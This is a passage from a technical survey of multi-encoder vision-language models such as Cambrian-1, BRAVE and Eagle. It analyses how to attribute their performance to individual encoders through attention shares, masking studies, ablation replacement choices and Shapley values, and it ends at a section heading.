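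Cambrian-1 applies this attention three times before the language model. One token can't hold everything in its 19 vectors, so Cambrian-1 also repeats the attention inside the language model, where the visual tokens collect features from the full maps again. This happens every three layers in the version with 8 billion parameters and every nine layers in the version with 34 billion. To remove an encoder from the finished model, a researcher therefore has to block it at all of these points.

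### Tests against simpler connectors

Tong and colleagues compared connectors, using the same four encoders and Vicuna-7B for each. The Resampler in the table also uses cross-attention, but each of its queries attends to the whole image.

| Family | Resampler | Channel concatenation | SVA, only before the language model | SVA, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.1 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
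| Knowledge | 46.5 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| OCR & Chart | 27.1 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 55.5 |
| Vision-Centric | 42.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 53.2 |

The aggregator beat concatenation mostly at reading text, where it scored 5.4 points higher, compared with 0.6 points higher on the Vision-Centric benchmarks. The Resampler's poor scores suggest that restricting each query to its own part of the image matters a lot, at least with this amount of training data.

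It is less clear that the improvement came from choosing among encoders. Concatenation used ConvNeXt's features on a 24 by 24 grid, while the aggregator used them on a 96 by 96 grid with features from earlier layers added. These finer features could account for much of the gain on text, regardless of the attention weights. Concatenation could have kept more detail by stacking neighbouring vectors, as Eagle does with SAM, but the comparison doesn't include this.

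Another experiment avoids the problem by using only CLIP. Each connector had to compress CLIP's 576 vectors into 36 tokens. The aggregator scored 31.4 on OCR & Chart and 46.9 on Vision-Centric, against 28.1 and 43.7 for interpolation followed by an ordinary projector. So the design has some value for compressing features, even with a single encoder.

More cross-attention also helped a little. In a smaller model with CLIP and ConvNeXt, going from two rounds of attention to four raised the OCR & Chart score from 52.1 to 52.8. Repeating the aggregation inside the language model raised it from 52.4 to 53.3.

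### Why attention shares are not reliance

The published shares are for Cambrian-1-8B, on everyday scenes (GQA), documents (DocVQA) and science diagrams (ScienceQA).

| Benchmark | ConvNeXt | SigLIP | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 27.7% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| DocVQA | 44.5% | 31.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| ScienceQA | 30.9% | 35.2% | 17.6% | 16.3% |

ConvNeXt's share is highest on documents, where DINOv2's share is less than half of what it is on everyday scenes. This matches what each encoder does well on its own. ConvNeXt supplies 16 of the 19 vectors, so it would get 84 percent if every vector had the same weight. The paper describes the shares on GQA as relatively uniform, but if the published figures are sums over each encoder's vectors, SigLIP's single vector gets 29.7 percent there and an average ConvNeXt vector gets 1.7 percent.

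The shares also can't depend on the question. Before the language model, the queries come from a learned vector and the image's features. Inside the language model, the queries are the visual tokens, which come before the question in the prompt, and each token can take information only from earlier ones. Cambrian-1 would therefore give the same shares for a photograph whether the user asked where the dog is or what the sign says. The table compares kinds of image, and none of its three benchmarks is from the Vision-Centric family.

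Even for a given image, an encoder's attention share doesn't account for the size of its value vectors. If SigLIP has a share of 30 percent and a value vector of length 1, it adds a vector of length 0.3 to the token. If DINOv2 has a share of 10 percent and a value vector of length 6, it adds one of length 0.6, which is twice as much with a third of the attention. Later layers may also make little use of one encoder's features, because the weights that multiply the token may be close to zero for the directions those features occupy.

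A large share doesn't make an encoder necessary either. If the encoder were missing, the softmax would divide its share among the others, which might contain the same information. Testing whether an encoder is necessary means altering its stream, as Wang and colleagues did when they masked Cambrian-1's encoders.

### BRAVE and the removal of encoders

*BRAVE* (Kar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2024) combines five frozen encoders: CLIP, EVA-CLIP, DINOv2, ViT-e (a large image classifier) and SILC (trained on image-text pairs and on matching parts of an image to the whole). It places all their vectors in one long sequence, and 160 learned queries gather information from it by cross-attention. Unlike Cambrian-1's aggregator, this connector does not restrict queries to matching regions, and it receives the question as an input, so its attention can change with the question. Kar and colleagues trained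 it on 100 million image-text pairs, which may be why its unrestricted attention worked better than Cambrian-1's Resampler. They did not test it on a benchmark devoted to reading text.

With images of 224 pixels, BRAVE scored 79.6 on VQAv2 and 51.5 on GQA, while the best single-encoder model scored 77.0 and 50.1. The difference was much larger on MMVP, 42.0 percent against 27.3, but BRAVE had an extra round of training on larger images before that test.

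During pre-training, Kar and colleagues hid each encoder's features 20 percent of the time to stop the connector from depending on one encoder. Because the model was trained with features sometimes missing, removing an encoder is a fairer test than for most models. Their supplement gives results for all 31 subsets of encoders. The table shows scores for captioning photographs from the COCO dataset, where BRAVE with all five encoders scored 146.5. The metric, CIDEr, measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. The last column gives scores for separate models, each trained with only that row's encoder.

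| Encoder | BRAVE without it | BRAVE with only it | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILC | 142.5 | 141.8 | 141.1 |
| ViT-e | 145.3 | 128.9 | 137.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | 146.4 | 129.9 | 140.9 |
| CLIP | 146.2 | 126.2 | 133.0 |
| DINOv2 | 146.6 | 45.0 | 127.6 |

As the paper reports, performance on average falls gradually for up to two removals and more steeply after that, but which encoders are left matters more than how many. SILC alone did almost as well as the other four together, and every subset that included SILC scored at least 141.8. SILC also mattered most on VQAv2, where removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points and removing any other single encoder lowered it by 0.6 or less.

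DINOv2's results show that a model may not rely on an encoder even when its features contain useful information. The separate model reached 127.6 with DINOv2, so the features contain enough information for decent captions. BRAVE reached only 45.0 from the same features, and lost nothing when they were missing. If the 20 percent chance applied to each encoder independently, BRAVE was trained with DINOv2 alone on about one of every 800 examples. But training with SILC alone was just as rare, and BRAVE did very well with it, so the rarity of these examples can't fully explain the low DINOv2 score.

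### Routing and gated attention

Cambrian-1 and BRAVE run every encoder on every image, but the model in *SCOPE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs only two. The vision encoder from Qwen2.5-VL always runs, and a small network called a router picks one more from SigLIP 2, two versions of DINOv3 and a ConvNeXt network. The router compares the question with the first encoder's features, scores each candidate and runs the one with the highest score.

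SCOPE averaged 62.3 over eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for a model that used all four extra encoders at once. It also needed 24 to 49 percent less computation. All eight benchmarks involve text, charts or tables, so the result is little evidence of how SCOPE handles spatial questions. A router that received only the image averaged 60.6. Adding the question helped most on DocVQA, InfoVQA and TextVQA, where questions vary a lot from one image to the next.

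Zhang and colleagues suggest that four extra encoders produce so many visual tokens that the language model has trouble finding the relevant ones. The number of tokens can't explain why SCOPE also beat the models with one fixed extra encoder, whose best scores averaged 56.2, because those models have no more tokens than SCOPE. SCOPE's advantage over them must come from the router's choices or from some other effect of training with four candidates.

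Routing makes one part of attribution easy, because an encoder that did not run can't have influenced the answer. But how often the router picks an encoder is a poor measure of that encoder's usefulness, because Zhang and colleagues added training penalties that push the router to use all four about equally. Without the penalties, it almost always chose the same encoder, and the average score fell to 55.8. The router's choice also doesn't show how much the encoder that always runs influenced the answer.

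*CoME-VL* (2026) gives its two encoders different roles. SigLIP 2's tokens act as queries, DINOv3's features supply the keys and values, and the model adds the result to SigLIP 2's tokens:

fused = SigLIP + tanh(γ) · CrossAttn(SigLIP, DINO)

The learned number γ starts at zero, so at first the language model receives only SigLIP 2's features. The softmax runs over positions in DINOv3's map, so its weights show where in the map the model takes features from, but don't measure how much each encoder contributes. Setting γ to zero after training would switch DINOv3 off without feeding the connector blank features, but SigLIP 2 and the language model would have adapted to working with DINOv3.

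*CoME-VL* reports average gains over Molmo, a model with one encoder, of 4.9 percentage points on understanding and 5.4 on grounding. The understanding figure averages results on charts, diagrams, tables and other images. The grounding figure averages results on counting and on pointing to a named object. Counting rose from 83.3 to 87.8. Pointing rose from 53.8 to 58.6 with a tolerance of three pixels and from 68.9 to 75.9 with a tolerance of five.

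These gains can't be attributed to DINOv3 alone, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way with only SigLIP 2. Replacing DINOv3 with the original DINO lowered the counting score to 85.9 but kept more than half of the improvement over Molmo. The choice of layers had a clearer effect on pointing. When the model used only the top layers of SigLIP 2, using later DINOv3 layers instead of earlier ones raised the three-pixel score from 52.4 to 57.0.

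### Back to one encoder

Several of Cambrian-1's developers dropped the extra encoders and the aggregator in their next model, which answers questions about video. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single SigLIP 2 encoder and a two-layer projector. Its developers say they chose the projector "primarily for its computational efficiency", which explains the choice of connector but not the use of a single encoder.

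Cambrian-S nevertheless did well on spatial questions. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 67.5 on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, directions and sizes in videos of rooms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.5. Most of that ability came from training data. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the same encoder on 590,000 spatial questions. Its score rose from 28.5 to 63.2 on VSI-Bench and from 73.5 to 77.9 on CV-Bench, which uses still images. In the Cambrian-1 experiments, adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt had raised the average of the two halves of CV-Bench by only 0.3 points, though with a weaker language model and far less training data.

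## Masking one encoder in a trained model

Masking takes little compute to test whether a finished model needs all its encoders, because it requires no new training. Wang and colleagues applied it to eight models. Most of these depend heavily on one encoder for reading text, but on other questions, switching off a single encoder often lowers the score very little. Lost information alone can't explain some of the scores. In one model, removing one encoder does more harm than removing all four, and using a different replacement value raises a score from 10.67 to 65.96.

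### Eight models and every combination of encoders

The eight models are Eagle-X5 7B, Eagle-X4 8B Plus, Eagle 2 9B, three sizes of Cambrian-1 (3B, 8B and 13B), DeepSeek-VL 7B (which combines SAM with SigLIP), and a 13B version of the interleaved CLIP and DINOv2 model. A model with n encoders has 2ⁿ combinations of encoders switched on and off, so Eagle-X5 has 32 and the eight models have 108 in total. Wang and colleagues tested every combination on 15 benchmarks and averaged the scores within each of the four families. To switch an encoder off, they replaced its output with zeros and changed nothing else.

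They summarise the effect of each encoder with the Conditional Utilization Rate (CUR), the share of the full model's score that disappears when that encoder is off:

CUR(i) = (score with all encoders − score without encoder i) / score with all encoders

Cambrian-1 8B scores 70.08 on OCR & Chart with all four encoders and 17.53 without ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's CUR is therefore (70.08 − 17.53) / 70.08, or 75 percent. A CUR near zero means the model does about as well without the encoder, and a negative CUR means it does better.

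The Information Gap (IG) is the difference between the highest and lowest CUR in a model. In this example, the other three encoders have CURs of 3.0 percent (SigLIP), 2.7 percent (CLIP) and 1.9 percent (DINOv2), so the IG is 75.0 − 1.9, or about 73 percentage points.

### Text reading and the other families

The table gives CURs in percent for Eagle-X5 and the largest Cambrian-1, calculated from the scores in the paper.

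| Model | Encoder off | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-X5 7B | CLIP | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| | ConvNeXt | 1.9 | 5.0 | 30.3 | 2.5 |
| | SAM | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | EVA-02 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 17.3 |
| | Pix2Struct | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Cambrian-1 13B | CLIP | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| | SigLIP | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| | DINOv2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
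| | ConvNeXt | 10.6 | 16.1 | 77.5 | 12.7 |

Cambrian-1 loses most of its ability to read text when ConvNeXt is masked, but masking any other single encoder has almost no effect on that ability. The 3B version behaves the same way, with a CUR of 70 percent for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is the only one of Cambrian-1's encoders that receives images of 1,024 pixels a side, so the others may be unable to resolve small print. Eagle-X5 has four encoders that receive images of that size, and it loses only 30 percent of its ability to read text when ConvNeXt is masked.

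Pix2Struct learned from screenshots, yet its CUR for text in Eagle-X5 is only 4 percent, which greatly understates what it can do. The OCR & Chart score falls from 66.6 to 63.8 without Pix2Struct, to 46.4 without ConvNeXt, and to 16.5 without both. Removing both loses 50 points, while the separate losses add up to only 23, so each encoder can partly stand in for the other. The General score is still 68.2 without both, so the model was otherwise working normally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CUR misses such overlaps because it removes only one encoder at a time. Shapley values account for them by averaging over all combinations of encoders.

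On General and Knowledge questions, the CURs are smaller and closer together. Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoders supply similar semantic features for these broad tasks and are largely interchangeable. For Knowledge, much of this apparent similarity arises because CUR divides by the whole score, including the large part that models can get without the image. The next table compares each loss in Eagle-X5 with the difference in score between all encoders on and all encoders off.

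| Family | All on | All off | Largest CUR | Same loss as a share of the on–off difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 70.8 | 31.9 | EVA-02, 10% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 54.8 | 43.7 | EVA-02, 7% | 34% |
| OCR & Chart | 66.6 | 7.5 | ConvNeXt, 30% | 34% |
| Vision-Centric | 67.5 | 46.7 | EVA-02, 17% | 56% |

By this measure, EVA-02 matters as much for Knowledge as ConvNeXt does for text, although EVA-02's CUR on Knowledge is less than a quarter of ConvNeXt's on text. In Cambrian-1 13B, ConvNeXt's CUR of 16 percent on Knowledge corresponds to 66 percent of the on–off difference. Many Knowledge questions come with labelled diagrams, so the model may need ConvNeXt to read the labels. The second measure also has a weakness, because a model that receives zeros in place of image features may do worse than one that receives no image.

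Wang and colleagues also report that performance usually declines gradually as they mask more encoders. With only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt on, Eagle-X5's overall score falls from 64.9 to 62.5, and the time per question falls from 750 to 603 milliseconds. That is useful for someone who wants a faster model, but the pair was picked as the best of ten after the scores were known. With only SAM and Pix2Struct on, the overall score is 37.6, not far above the 32.5 with every encoder masked.

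The results for Eagle 2 are harder to interpret because the caption lists its encoders as SAM and SigLIP, while another table in the same paper correctly lists SigLIP and ConvNeXt. Switching off one encoder lowers OCR & Chart from 86.5 to 59.1 and leaves General almost unchanged. Switching off the other lowers General from 75.6 to 67.4 and OCR & Chart only to 83.4. Judging by the other models, the encoder that matters for text is probably ConvNeXt, although the caption implies it is SigLIP.

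### DINOv2 beside a text-trained encoder

Prismatic is not among the eight models, and no published study appears to have masked its encoders. The closest test is in *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes a robot-control model with the same two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. That test used a version trained without DINOv2 instead of masking DINOv2 in the trained model. The masking evidence on DINOv2 therefore comes from the interleaved model and Cambrian-1.

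| Interleaved 13B model | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 47.89 | 48.99 | 4.33 | 59.70 |
| CLIP only | 47.14 | 49.55 | 4.30 | 57.44 |
| DINOv2 only | 22.41 | 46.27 | 0.80 | 43.53 |
| Both off | 24.17 | 45.47 | 0.73 | 49.26 |

Without DINOv2, the Vision-Centric score falls by 2.3 points and the other scores barely move. That is the family where DINOv2 should help, but the effect is small for an encoder that supplies half of the visual tokens. (The model reads almost no text even with both encoders on, so the OCR & Chart column is uninformative.)

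Without CLIP, the Vision-Centric score fell by 16.2 points. The model did worse with only DINOv2's features than with both encoders off, so the drop can't all come from losing information that CLIP supplied. The full model scored 10.4 points higher than the model with both encoders off, and the model with only CLIP scored 8.2 points higher.

In two of the three sizes of Cambrian-1, DINOv2 has the second-highest Vision-Centric CUR, after ConvNeXt. DINOv2's is 6.2 percent in the 3B version and 3.8 percent in the 13B version, compared with 11.0 and 12.7 percent for ConvNeXt. So these two models rely on DINOv2 somewhat for visual questions, and more than on CLIP or SigLIP. It is unclear whether they rely on it for spatial questions in particular, because the Vision-Centric average combines those with counting and fine detail.

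### When one missing encoder is worse than four

Eagle-X4 scores 66.48 on General with all four encoders on, 25.60 with all four off, and 10.99 with only EVA-02 off. In the last case the language model still received features from CLIP, ConvNeXt and Pix2Struct, so it had more information about the image than with all four off and should have been able to score at least as well. The zeros that replaced EVA-02's features must have disrupted how the model processed the other three streams.

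All seven combinations that mask EVA-02 but leave at least one other encoder on score below the fully masked model in all four families. Several General scores are around 7, which suggests that the model often failed to produce a valid answer.

A plausible but untested explanation is that EVA-02's features affect how much of the other streams the projector passes on. With only EVA-02 masked, the language model may receive tokens that vary from patch to patch in ways that did not occur in training. With all four streams at zero, every patch produces the same token, and the model may more easily ignore the image and answer from the question.

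Eagle-X5 also contains EVA-02 and joins features the same way, but masking EVA-02 only lowers its General score from 70.77 to 63.63. The CUR for EVA-02 on General is thus 83 percent in the first Eagle model and 10 percent in Eagle-X5. An unknown part of the 83 percent is damage from the masking itself, so these figures don't show that the first model gets eight times as much of its information from EVA-02.

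Zeros have a different side effect in Cambrian-1, where they still take up some of the attention. By the formulas for its spatial vision aggregator, a vector of zeros has a key of zero and therefore an attention score of zero, and the exponential of zero is one. Suppose that at one grid position the scores are 3 for SigLIP, 2 for CLIP and 1 for DINOv2, and that all 16 of ConvNeXt's vectors are zero. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and sixteen 1s, which add up to 46.2. About 35 percent of the attention then goes to vectors with no content. SigLIP gets 43 percent, but would get 67 percent if the model left ConvNeXt out of the softmax.

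CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 each supply one vector per position, so zeroing any of them wastes much less attention than zeroing ConvNeXt. This could inflate ConvNeXt's CUR relative to theirs, but it probably explains little of the collapse in text reading. Without ConvNeXt, Cambrian-1 8B's General score only fell from 67.47 to 66.69, so the aggregator still delivered usable features from the other encoders. A sharp drop in one benchmark family while the others hold steady is much better evidence of reliance than a drop in all of them.

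### Zeros, averages and features from another image

Write s(x) for the features that one encoder produces for image x. Researchers commonly replace them in one of three ways:

- **Zero-masking:** put 0 in place of s(x).
- **Mean-masking:** put in the average of s(x′) over many images x′.
- **Resampling:** put in s(x′) for one other image x′, chosen at random.

If a feature varies between 4 and 6 depending on the image, with an average of 5, all of its information is in that variation. Training adjusted the projector's other weights and biases to an input of about 5. Replacing the feature with 5 removes the information and leaves the projector close to its usual operating range. Replacing it with 0 removes the same information, but also shifts the projector's input by 5 from its average, whereas images shift it by at most 1.

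In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by the replacement itself "spoofing". Spoofing can make a model treat the input as a different one, or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A CUR is meant to measure deletion but also includes spoofing.

How much spoofing each method causes depends on the model. Zeros are reasonably safe if the developers sometimes hid streams during training, as Kar and colleagues did with BRAVE. Averages work well when a feature's values cluster around a single centre, but otherwise the average may be a value that no image produces. For example, if a feature is 10 for pages of text and 0 for everything else, and one image in five is a page of text, the average is 2. Resampling gives the model features that the encoder does produce, but in combinations that did not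 occur in training, such as CLIP features of a dog with ConvNeXt features of a receipt. The model may then answer from the wrong image.

Li and Janson measured the size of this problem in GPT-2-small, a language model. Their alternative, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant that changes the model's predictions least. Like zeros, this constant contains no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zeros must be spoofing. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the loss with the optimal constant was, for the median component, 11 percent of the loss with zeros, 33 percent of the loss with averages and 18 percent of the loss with resampling. Zeros therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as it was. These components were attention heads and small sub-networks, so the ratios may be quite different for a whole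 vision encoder.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly argues that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later layers outside the range of inputs they were trained on. In its experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components when the rest were set to zero.

Wang and colleagues compared zeros with averages on four benchmarks, using Eagle-X4.

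| Encoders on | Replacement for the rest | MMBench | MMVP | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | – | 71.39 | 71.00 | 80.16 | 66.29 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | Zeros | 70.62 | 70.67 | 79.64 | 65.91 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | Averages | 69.85 | 69.00 | 79.59 | 65.86 |
| EVA-02 | Zeros | 62.29 | 66.00 | 72.06 | 10.67 |
| EVA-02 | Averages | 69.76 | 69.00 | 79.97 | 65.96 |

Masking with zeros and masking with averages give similar results while ConvNeXt is on. When only EVA-02 is left, the results for text reading differ sharply. Masking ConvNeXt with zeros lowers the TextVQA score by 55 points, while masking it with averages does not lower it.

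The meaning of this result depends on what Wang and colleagues averaged, which they describe only as the features' "element-wise mean". They could have averaged in at least three ways. An average over many images would be the same for every input, so it would contain no information about the particular image. An average over all the patches of the same image would preserve a summary of its content, perhaps including some trace of the words in it. A single number, averaged over every feature value for the image, would preserve the overall scale of the features and almost nothing else.

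If the averages contained no image information, EVA-02 could supply nearly everything Eagle-X4 needs for TextVQA, and the drop to 10.67 was almost entirely an effect of the zeros. The zero-based CURs for text in this model would then be far too high. If the averages did contain image information, the high score comes partly from that leak and is no evidence that ConvNeXt is redundant. There is some reason to suspect a leak, because EVA-02 read text much worse than ConvNeXt in Shi and colleagues' single-encoder models. It would be surprising if EVA-02 alone kept 99.5 percent of the full model's score on another text benchmark. But those were different models, and TextVQA may need less fine detail.

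Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign of redundancy and as support for zero-masking, which they call a "more stringent" measure. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a method that turns a loss of half a percent into a loss of 84 percent is measuring something else. Replacing all four streams with their averages would be an easy way to check whether the averages leak information about the image. If the model still answered questions about the image better than it does with no image, they must.

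Another option is to blank the image instead of the features. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) does this for vision encoders attached to robot-control models. Compared with blank images, real images reduced the prediction error by roughly 13 to 25 percent in a model with 450 million parameters and by 50 to 95 percent in one with 3.3 billion. According to the paper, general conclusions about model size would also require a control with shuffled images. In a model with several encoders, blanking the image for one of them would produce features that this encoder can output, but they would be the features of a black picture and would conflict with the other encoders' features.

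Even with a harmless replacement, masking would test the finished model, not one trained without the encoder. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) shows the difference when a whole input is removed. In 27 settings, models trained with images and another kind of input generally did worse without the image than models that had never used images. The gap averaged 4.74 points on the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. Retraining experiments are needed to tell whether the same happens with a single encoder.

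### Does SigLIP harm Cambrian-1?

The study's most striking negative CUR is SigLIP's in Cambrian-1 8B. Masking SigLIP raises the model's Vision-Centric score from 56.65 to 65.80, a gain of 16 percent. Wang and colleagues see this as proof that SigLIP supplies conflicting signals that the aggregator can't resolve.

The 8B version's starting Vision-Centric score looks wrong, though. With all encoders on, the 3B version scores 64.57 and the 13B version 65.21, so the 8B version is about eight points below a much smaller model. It has no such deficit elsewhere. On OCR & Chart, it scores 70.08, slightly more than the 13B version. So masking SigLIP only brought the 8B version up to the level of the other two. Masking SigLIP lowered the Vision-Centric score by 1.7 points in the 3B version and 1.0 point in the 13B version.

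Turning off CLIP and DINOv2 while leaving SigLIP on also raises the 8B model's score, to 63.24. If SigLIP's features were harmful in themselves, this combination should have scored badly too.

Wang and colleagues average three benchmarks for this family. If one benchmark accounted for the whole 9.15-point gain, its score would have risen by about 27 points. An error in running or scoring that benchmark could cause such a rise, for instance if the model gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't parse. An unusual interaction among all four encoders is also possible. They report only the family average for this model, and the separate benchmark scores would help decide between these explanations.

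The gain also affects one of the study's main claims, that Cambrian-1 8B performs best with three of its four encoders. Without SigLIP, the model's overall score rises from 63.02 to 65.28. The whole increase comes from the Vision-Centric family, since the changes in the other three families almost exactly cancel out. In the 3B and 13B versions, no smaller combination of encoders beats the full set.

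Masking improves scores in other cases too, but only slightly. Masking Pix2Struct raises Eagle-X4's General score from 66.48 to 67.77, and masking DINOv2 raises the interleaved model's Knowledge score by about half a point. Without error margins, it is hard to know whether these encoders actually lowered the scores.

### What the Information Gap measures

Wang and colleagues use the IG to measure how unevenly a model's encoders contribute, and also as a sign of redundancy. DeepSeek-VL shows that unevenness and redundancy are different. Its OCR & Chart score is 53.96 with both encoders on, 27.80 without SAM and 27.53 without SigLIP. The CURs are therefore 48.5 and 49.0 percent, and the IG is only half a percentage point. Neither encoder is redundant, since the model loses about half of its score when either one is masked.

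Two identical encoders could produce the same low IG. If the model worked as well with either one alone as with both, each encoder would have a CUR of zero, so the IG would also be zero. A model can also have a high IG and still need both encoders. For example, if one encoder has a CUR of 80 percent and the other has 30 percent, the IG is 50 points.

With SigLIP off, DeepSeek-VL has only SAM left but keeps half of its text score, even though SAM read almost no text in Shi and colleagues' tests with frozen encoders. A CUR from one model is therefore a poor guide to the same encoder's role in another.

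Wang and colleagues' evidence that larger language models make encoders more redundant mostly shows greater imbalance between the encoders. They report that in Cambrian-1 the IG rises from 22.42 to 27.82 percent as the language model grows, but most of that rise reflects a greater dependence on ConvNeXt. Masking ConvNeXt lowers the overall score by 24 percent in the 3B version and by 30 percent in the 13B version. The lowest CUR, a more direct sign of redundancy, falls only from 2.6 to 1.4 percent.

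## Dividing credit among encoders with Shapley values

Masking one encoder measures only what that encoder adds when all the others are on. The Shapley value averages what it adds over every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley devised this method in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For text questions in Cambrian-1, Shapley values and masking give nearly the same result, with most of the credit going to ConvNeXt. For visual questions, SigLIP looks helpful by its Shapley value, although masking had made it look harmful.

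### How a single removal misses shared information

Suppose a model with two encoders scores 60 with both on, 60 with either one alone and 20 with neither. Each encoder then has a CUR of zero, although masking both lowers the score by 40 points.

Cambrian-1 8B comes close to this on General questions. It scores 67.47 with all four encoders, 66.57 without CLIP, 66.68 without DINOv2, 66.69 without ConvNeXt and 69.29 without SigLIP. These four separate losses add up to less than one point, but masking all four encoders together lowers the score by 44 points, to 23.33.

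The opposite error happens when encoders work only in combination. If the invented model scored 60 with both encoders and 20 with one or neither, removing either encoder would lower the score by 40 points. The two losses would add up to 80, twice what the encoders contribute together.

### The formula and its justification

Write v(S) for the model's score when only the encoders in the set S are on, and v(∅) for its score when all are off. With n encoders, the Shapley value of encoder i is

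φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of encoders in S. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the same formula for whole types of input, with predictive performance as v.

The second bracket is the gain from switching on encoder i when only the encoders in S are already on. The first is the probability that exactly those encoders come before i if the encoders are switched on in random order. Four encoders have 24 possible orders. A given encoder comes first in six of them and last in six, so those two gains each have a weight of 1/4. Otherwise, the encoders before it are one of the other three or a pair of them, which gives six possible sets. Each set occurs in two of the 24 orders, so each of those six gains has a weight of 1/12.

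In the example with shared information, each encoder adds 40 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 20.

No other way of dividing the credit has all four of the following properties:

- The values add up to the whole difference between all encoders on and all off.
- Two encoders that add the same amount to every combination get the same value.
- An encoder that never changes the score gets zero.
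- The value for an average of several benchmarks is the average of the values for each benchmark.

Single removals lack only the first of these properties. The properties justify the division of the points, but they don't guarantee that the scores v(S) measure the right thing.

### A worked example with Cambrian-1

Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 combinations of Cambrian-1 8B's encoders but did not publish Shapley values. All the Shapley values and interactions below for Cambrian-1, DeepSeek-VL and Eagle are new calculations from their scores. The next table shows ConvNeXt's gain on OCR & Chart in every context.

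| Already on | Without ConvNeXt | With ConvNeXt | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 60.57 | 54.66 | 1/4 |
| CLIP | 10.14 | 66.75 | 56.61 | 1/12 |
| SigLIP | 10.13 | 66.40 | 56.27 | 1/12 |
| DINOv2 | 5.49 | 63.91 | 58.42 | 1/12 |
| CLIP, SigLIP | 16.71 | 68.74 | 52.03 | 1/12 |
| CLIP, DINOv2 | 10.70 | 67.96 | 57.26 | 1/12 |
| SigLIP, DINOv2 | 10.62 | 68.19 | 57.57 | 1/12 |
| All three | 17.53 | 70.08 | 52.55 | 1/4 |

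The weighted average for ConvNeXt is 55.0 points. ConvNeXt adds between 52 and 58 points whichever other encoders are on, so the order in which encoders are added hardly matters. From the same 16 scores, CLIP and SigLIP get 4.1 points each and DINOv2 gets 0.9.

The next table gives each encoder's Shapley value, in points, for all four families, with the loss from masking only that encoder in brackets. Some columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

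| Encoder | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 15.4 (0.8) | 7.1 (6.5) | 55.0 (52.6) | 8.7 (0.8) |
| CLIP | 13.0 (0.9) | 1.8 (1.7) | 4.1 (1.9) | 7.4 (3.2) |
| SigLIP | 12.9 (−1.8) | 3.0 (−0.2) | 4.1 (2.1) | 3.5 (−9.2) |
| DINOv2 | 2.9 (0.8) | 0.9 (2.0) | 0.9 (1.3) | 1.2 (−0.8) |
| Sum | 44.1 (0.7) | 12.8 (10.1) | 64.2 (57.9) | 20.8 (−5.9) |

On General questions, three encoders that had looked dispensable share most of the credit about equally. DINOv2 gets little credit in any family.

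SigLIP's Vision-Centric result changes sign. The gains behind it are as follows.

| Already on | Without SigLIP | With SigLIP | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 47.38 | 11.55 | 1/4 |
| CLIP | 49.39 | 56.95 | 7.56 | 1/12 |
| DINOv2 | 38.30 | 55.16 | 16.86 | 1/12 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.93 | 63.24 | 7.31 | 1/12 |
| CLIP, DINOv2 | 57.53 | 55.84 | −1.69 | 1/12 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 55.61 | 57.43 | 1.82 | 1/12 |
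| DINOv2, ConvNeXt | 50.31 | 53.47 | 3.16 | 1/12 |
| All three | 65.80 | 56.65 | −9.15 | 1/4 |

SigLIP raises the score in six of the eight contexts. Masking it in the full model tests the context where it does the most harm, and the result depends on the full model's doubtful score of 56.65. If the true score were 65, about the same as for the 3B and 13B versions, masking SigLIP would raise it by 0.8 points instead of 9.2, while SigLIP's Shapley value would rise only from 3.5 to 5.6. An error in the full model's score changes the measured effect of masking any one encoder by the whole error. It shifts every Shapley value by a quarter of the error, so their order stays the same.

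The 13B version, whose full score looks normal, supports the positive value for SigLIP. Its Vision-Centric values are 12.9 for ConvNeXt, 4.5 for CLIP, 3.7 for SigLIP and 3.1 for DINOv2. SigLIP's value is almost the same as in the 8B version, even though masking SigLIP alone lowers the 13B score by 1.0 point and raises the 8B score by 9.2.

DINOv2's result is less stable. In the 8B version, adding it to CLIP and ConvNeXt raises the score by 10.2 points, but adding it to SigLIP and ConvNeXt lowers the score by 9.8, so its average of 1.2 is a poor summary. In the 13B version it helps in all eight contexts, by 1.6 to 6.7 points.

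### A positive value does not make an encoder necessary

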